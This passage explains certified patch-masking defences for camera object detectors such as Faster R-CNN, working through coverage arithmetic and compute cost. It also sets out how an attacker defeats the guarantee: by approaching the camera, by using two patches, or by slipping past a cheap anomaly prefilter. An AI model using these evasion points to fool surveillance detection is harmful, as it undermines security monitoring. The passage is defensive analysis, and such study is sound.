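In a 1,280 by 720 pixel frame showing a view 10 metres across, a 40 cm patch is 51 pixels wide. A cover of 102 by 102 pixels, moved 52 pixels at a time, has 312 positions, and at least one of them would hide the patch. Yankelev and colleagues measured 0.043 seconds per image for the object detector Faster R-CNN, so running it once for each position would take about 13 seconds.

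The guarantee would no longer hold once the person walked closer. At half the distance the patch is 102 pixels wide, and most covers would leave part of it showing. The operator has to choose the size limit in pixels, and the attacker can exceed it by moving closer. A second patch would also break the guarantee, since one cover may not hide both. Allowing for two patches means trying every pair of covers as well, or nearly 49,000 predictions per frame.

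Classification is also easier to check than object detection. If the frame shows a scene 10 metres across, each cover hides an 80 cm square, enough to hide much of a pedestrian and all of a small dog. Bounding boxes will disappear from clean frames as the cover moves, so the defence can't treat every difference as an attack. Specialised methods such as DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker handle this with more elaborate comparisons.

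If an operator saved time by running a fast anomaly score on every frame and the certified check only on frames that scored high, an attacker who got past the score would never face the check, and the guarantee would be lost. Checking frames at fixed intervals avoids this. At 13 seconds per frame, the system could check two frames while someone with a patch spends half a minute crossing the car park, and the guarantee would apply to both if the patch stayed within the size limit.
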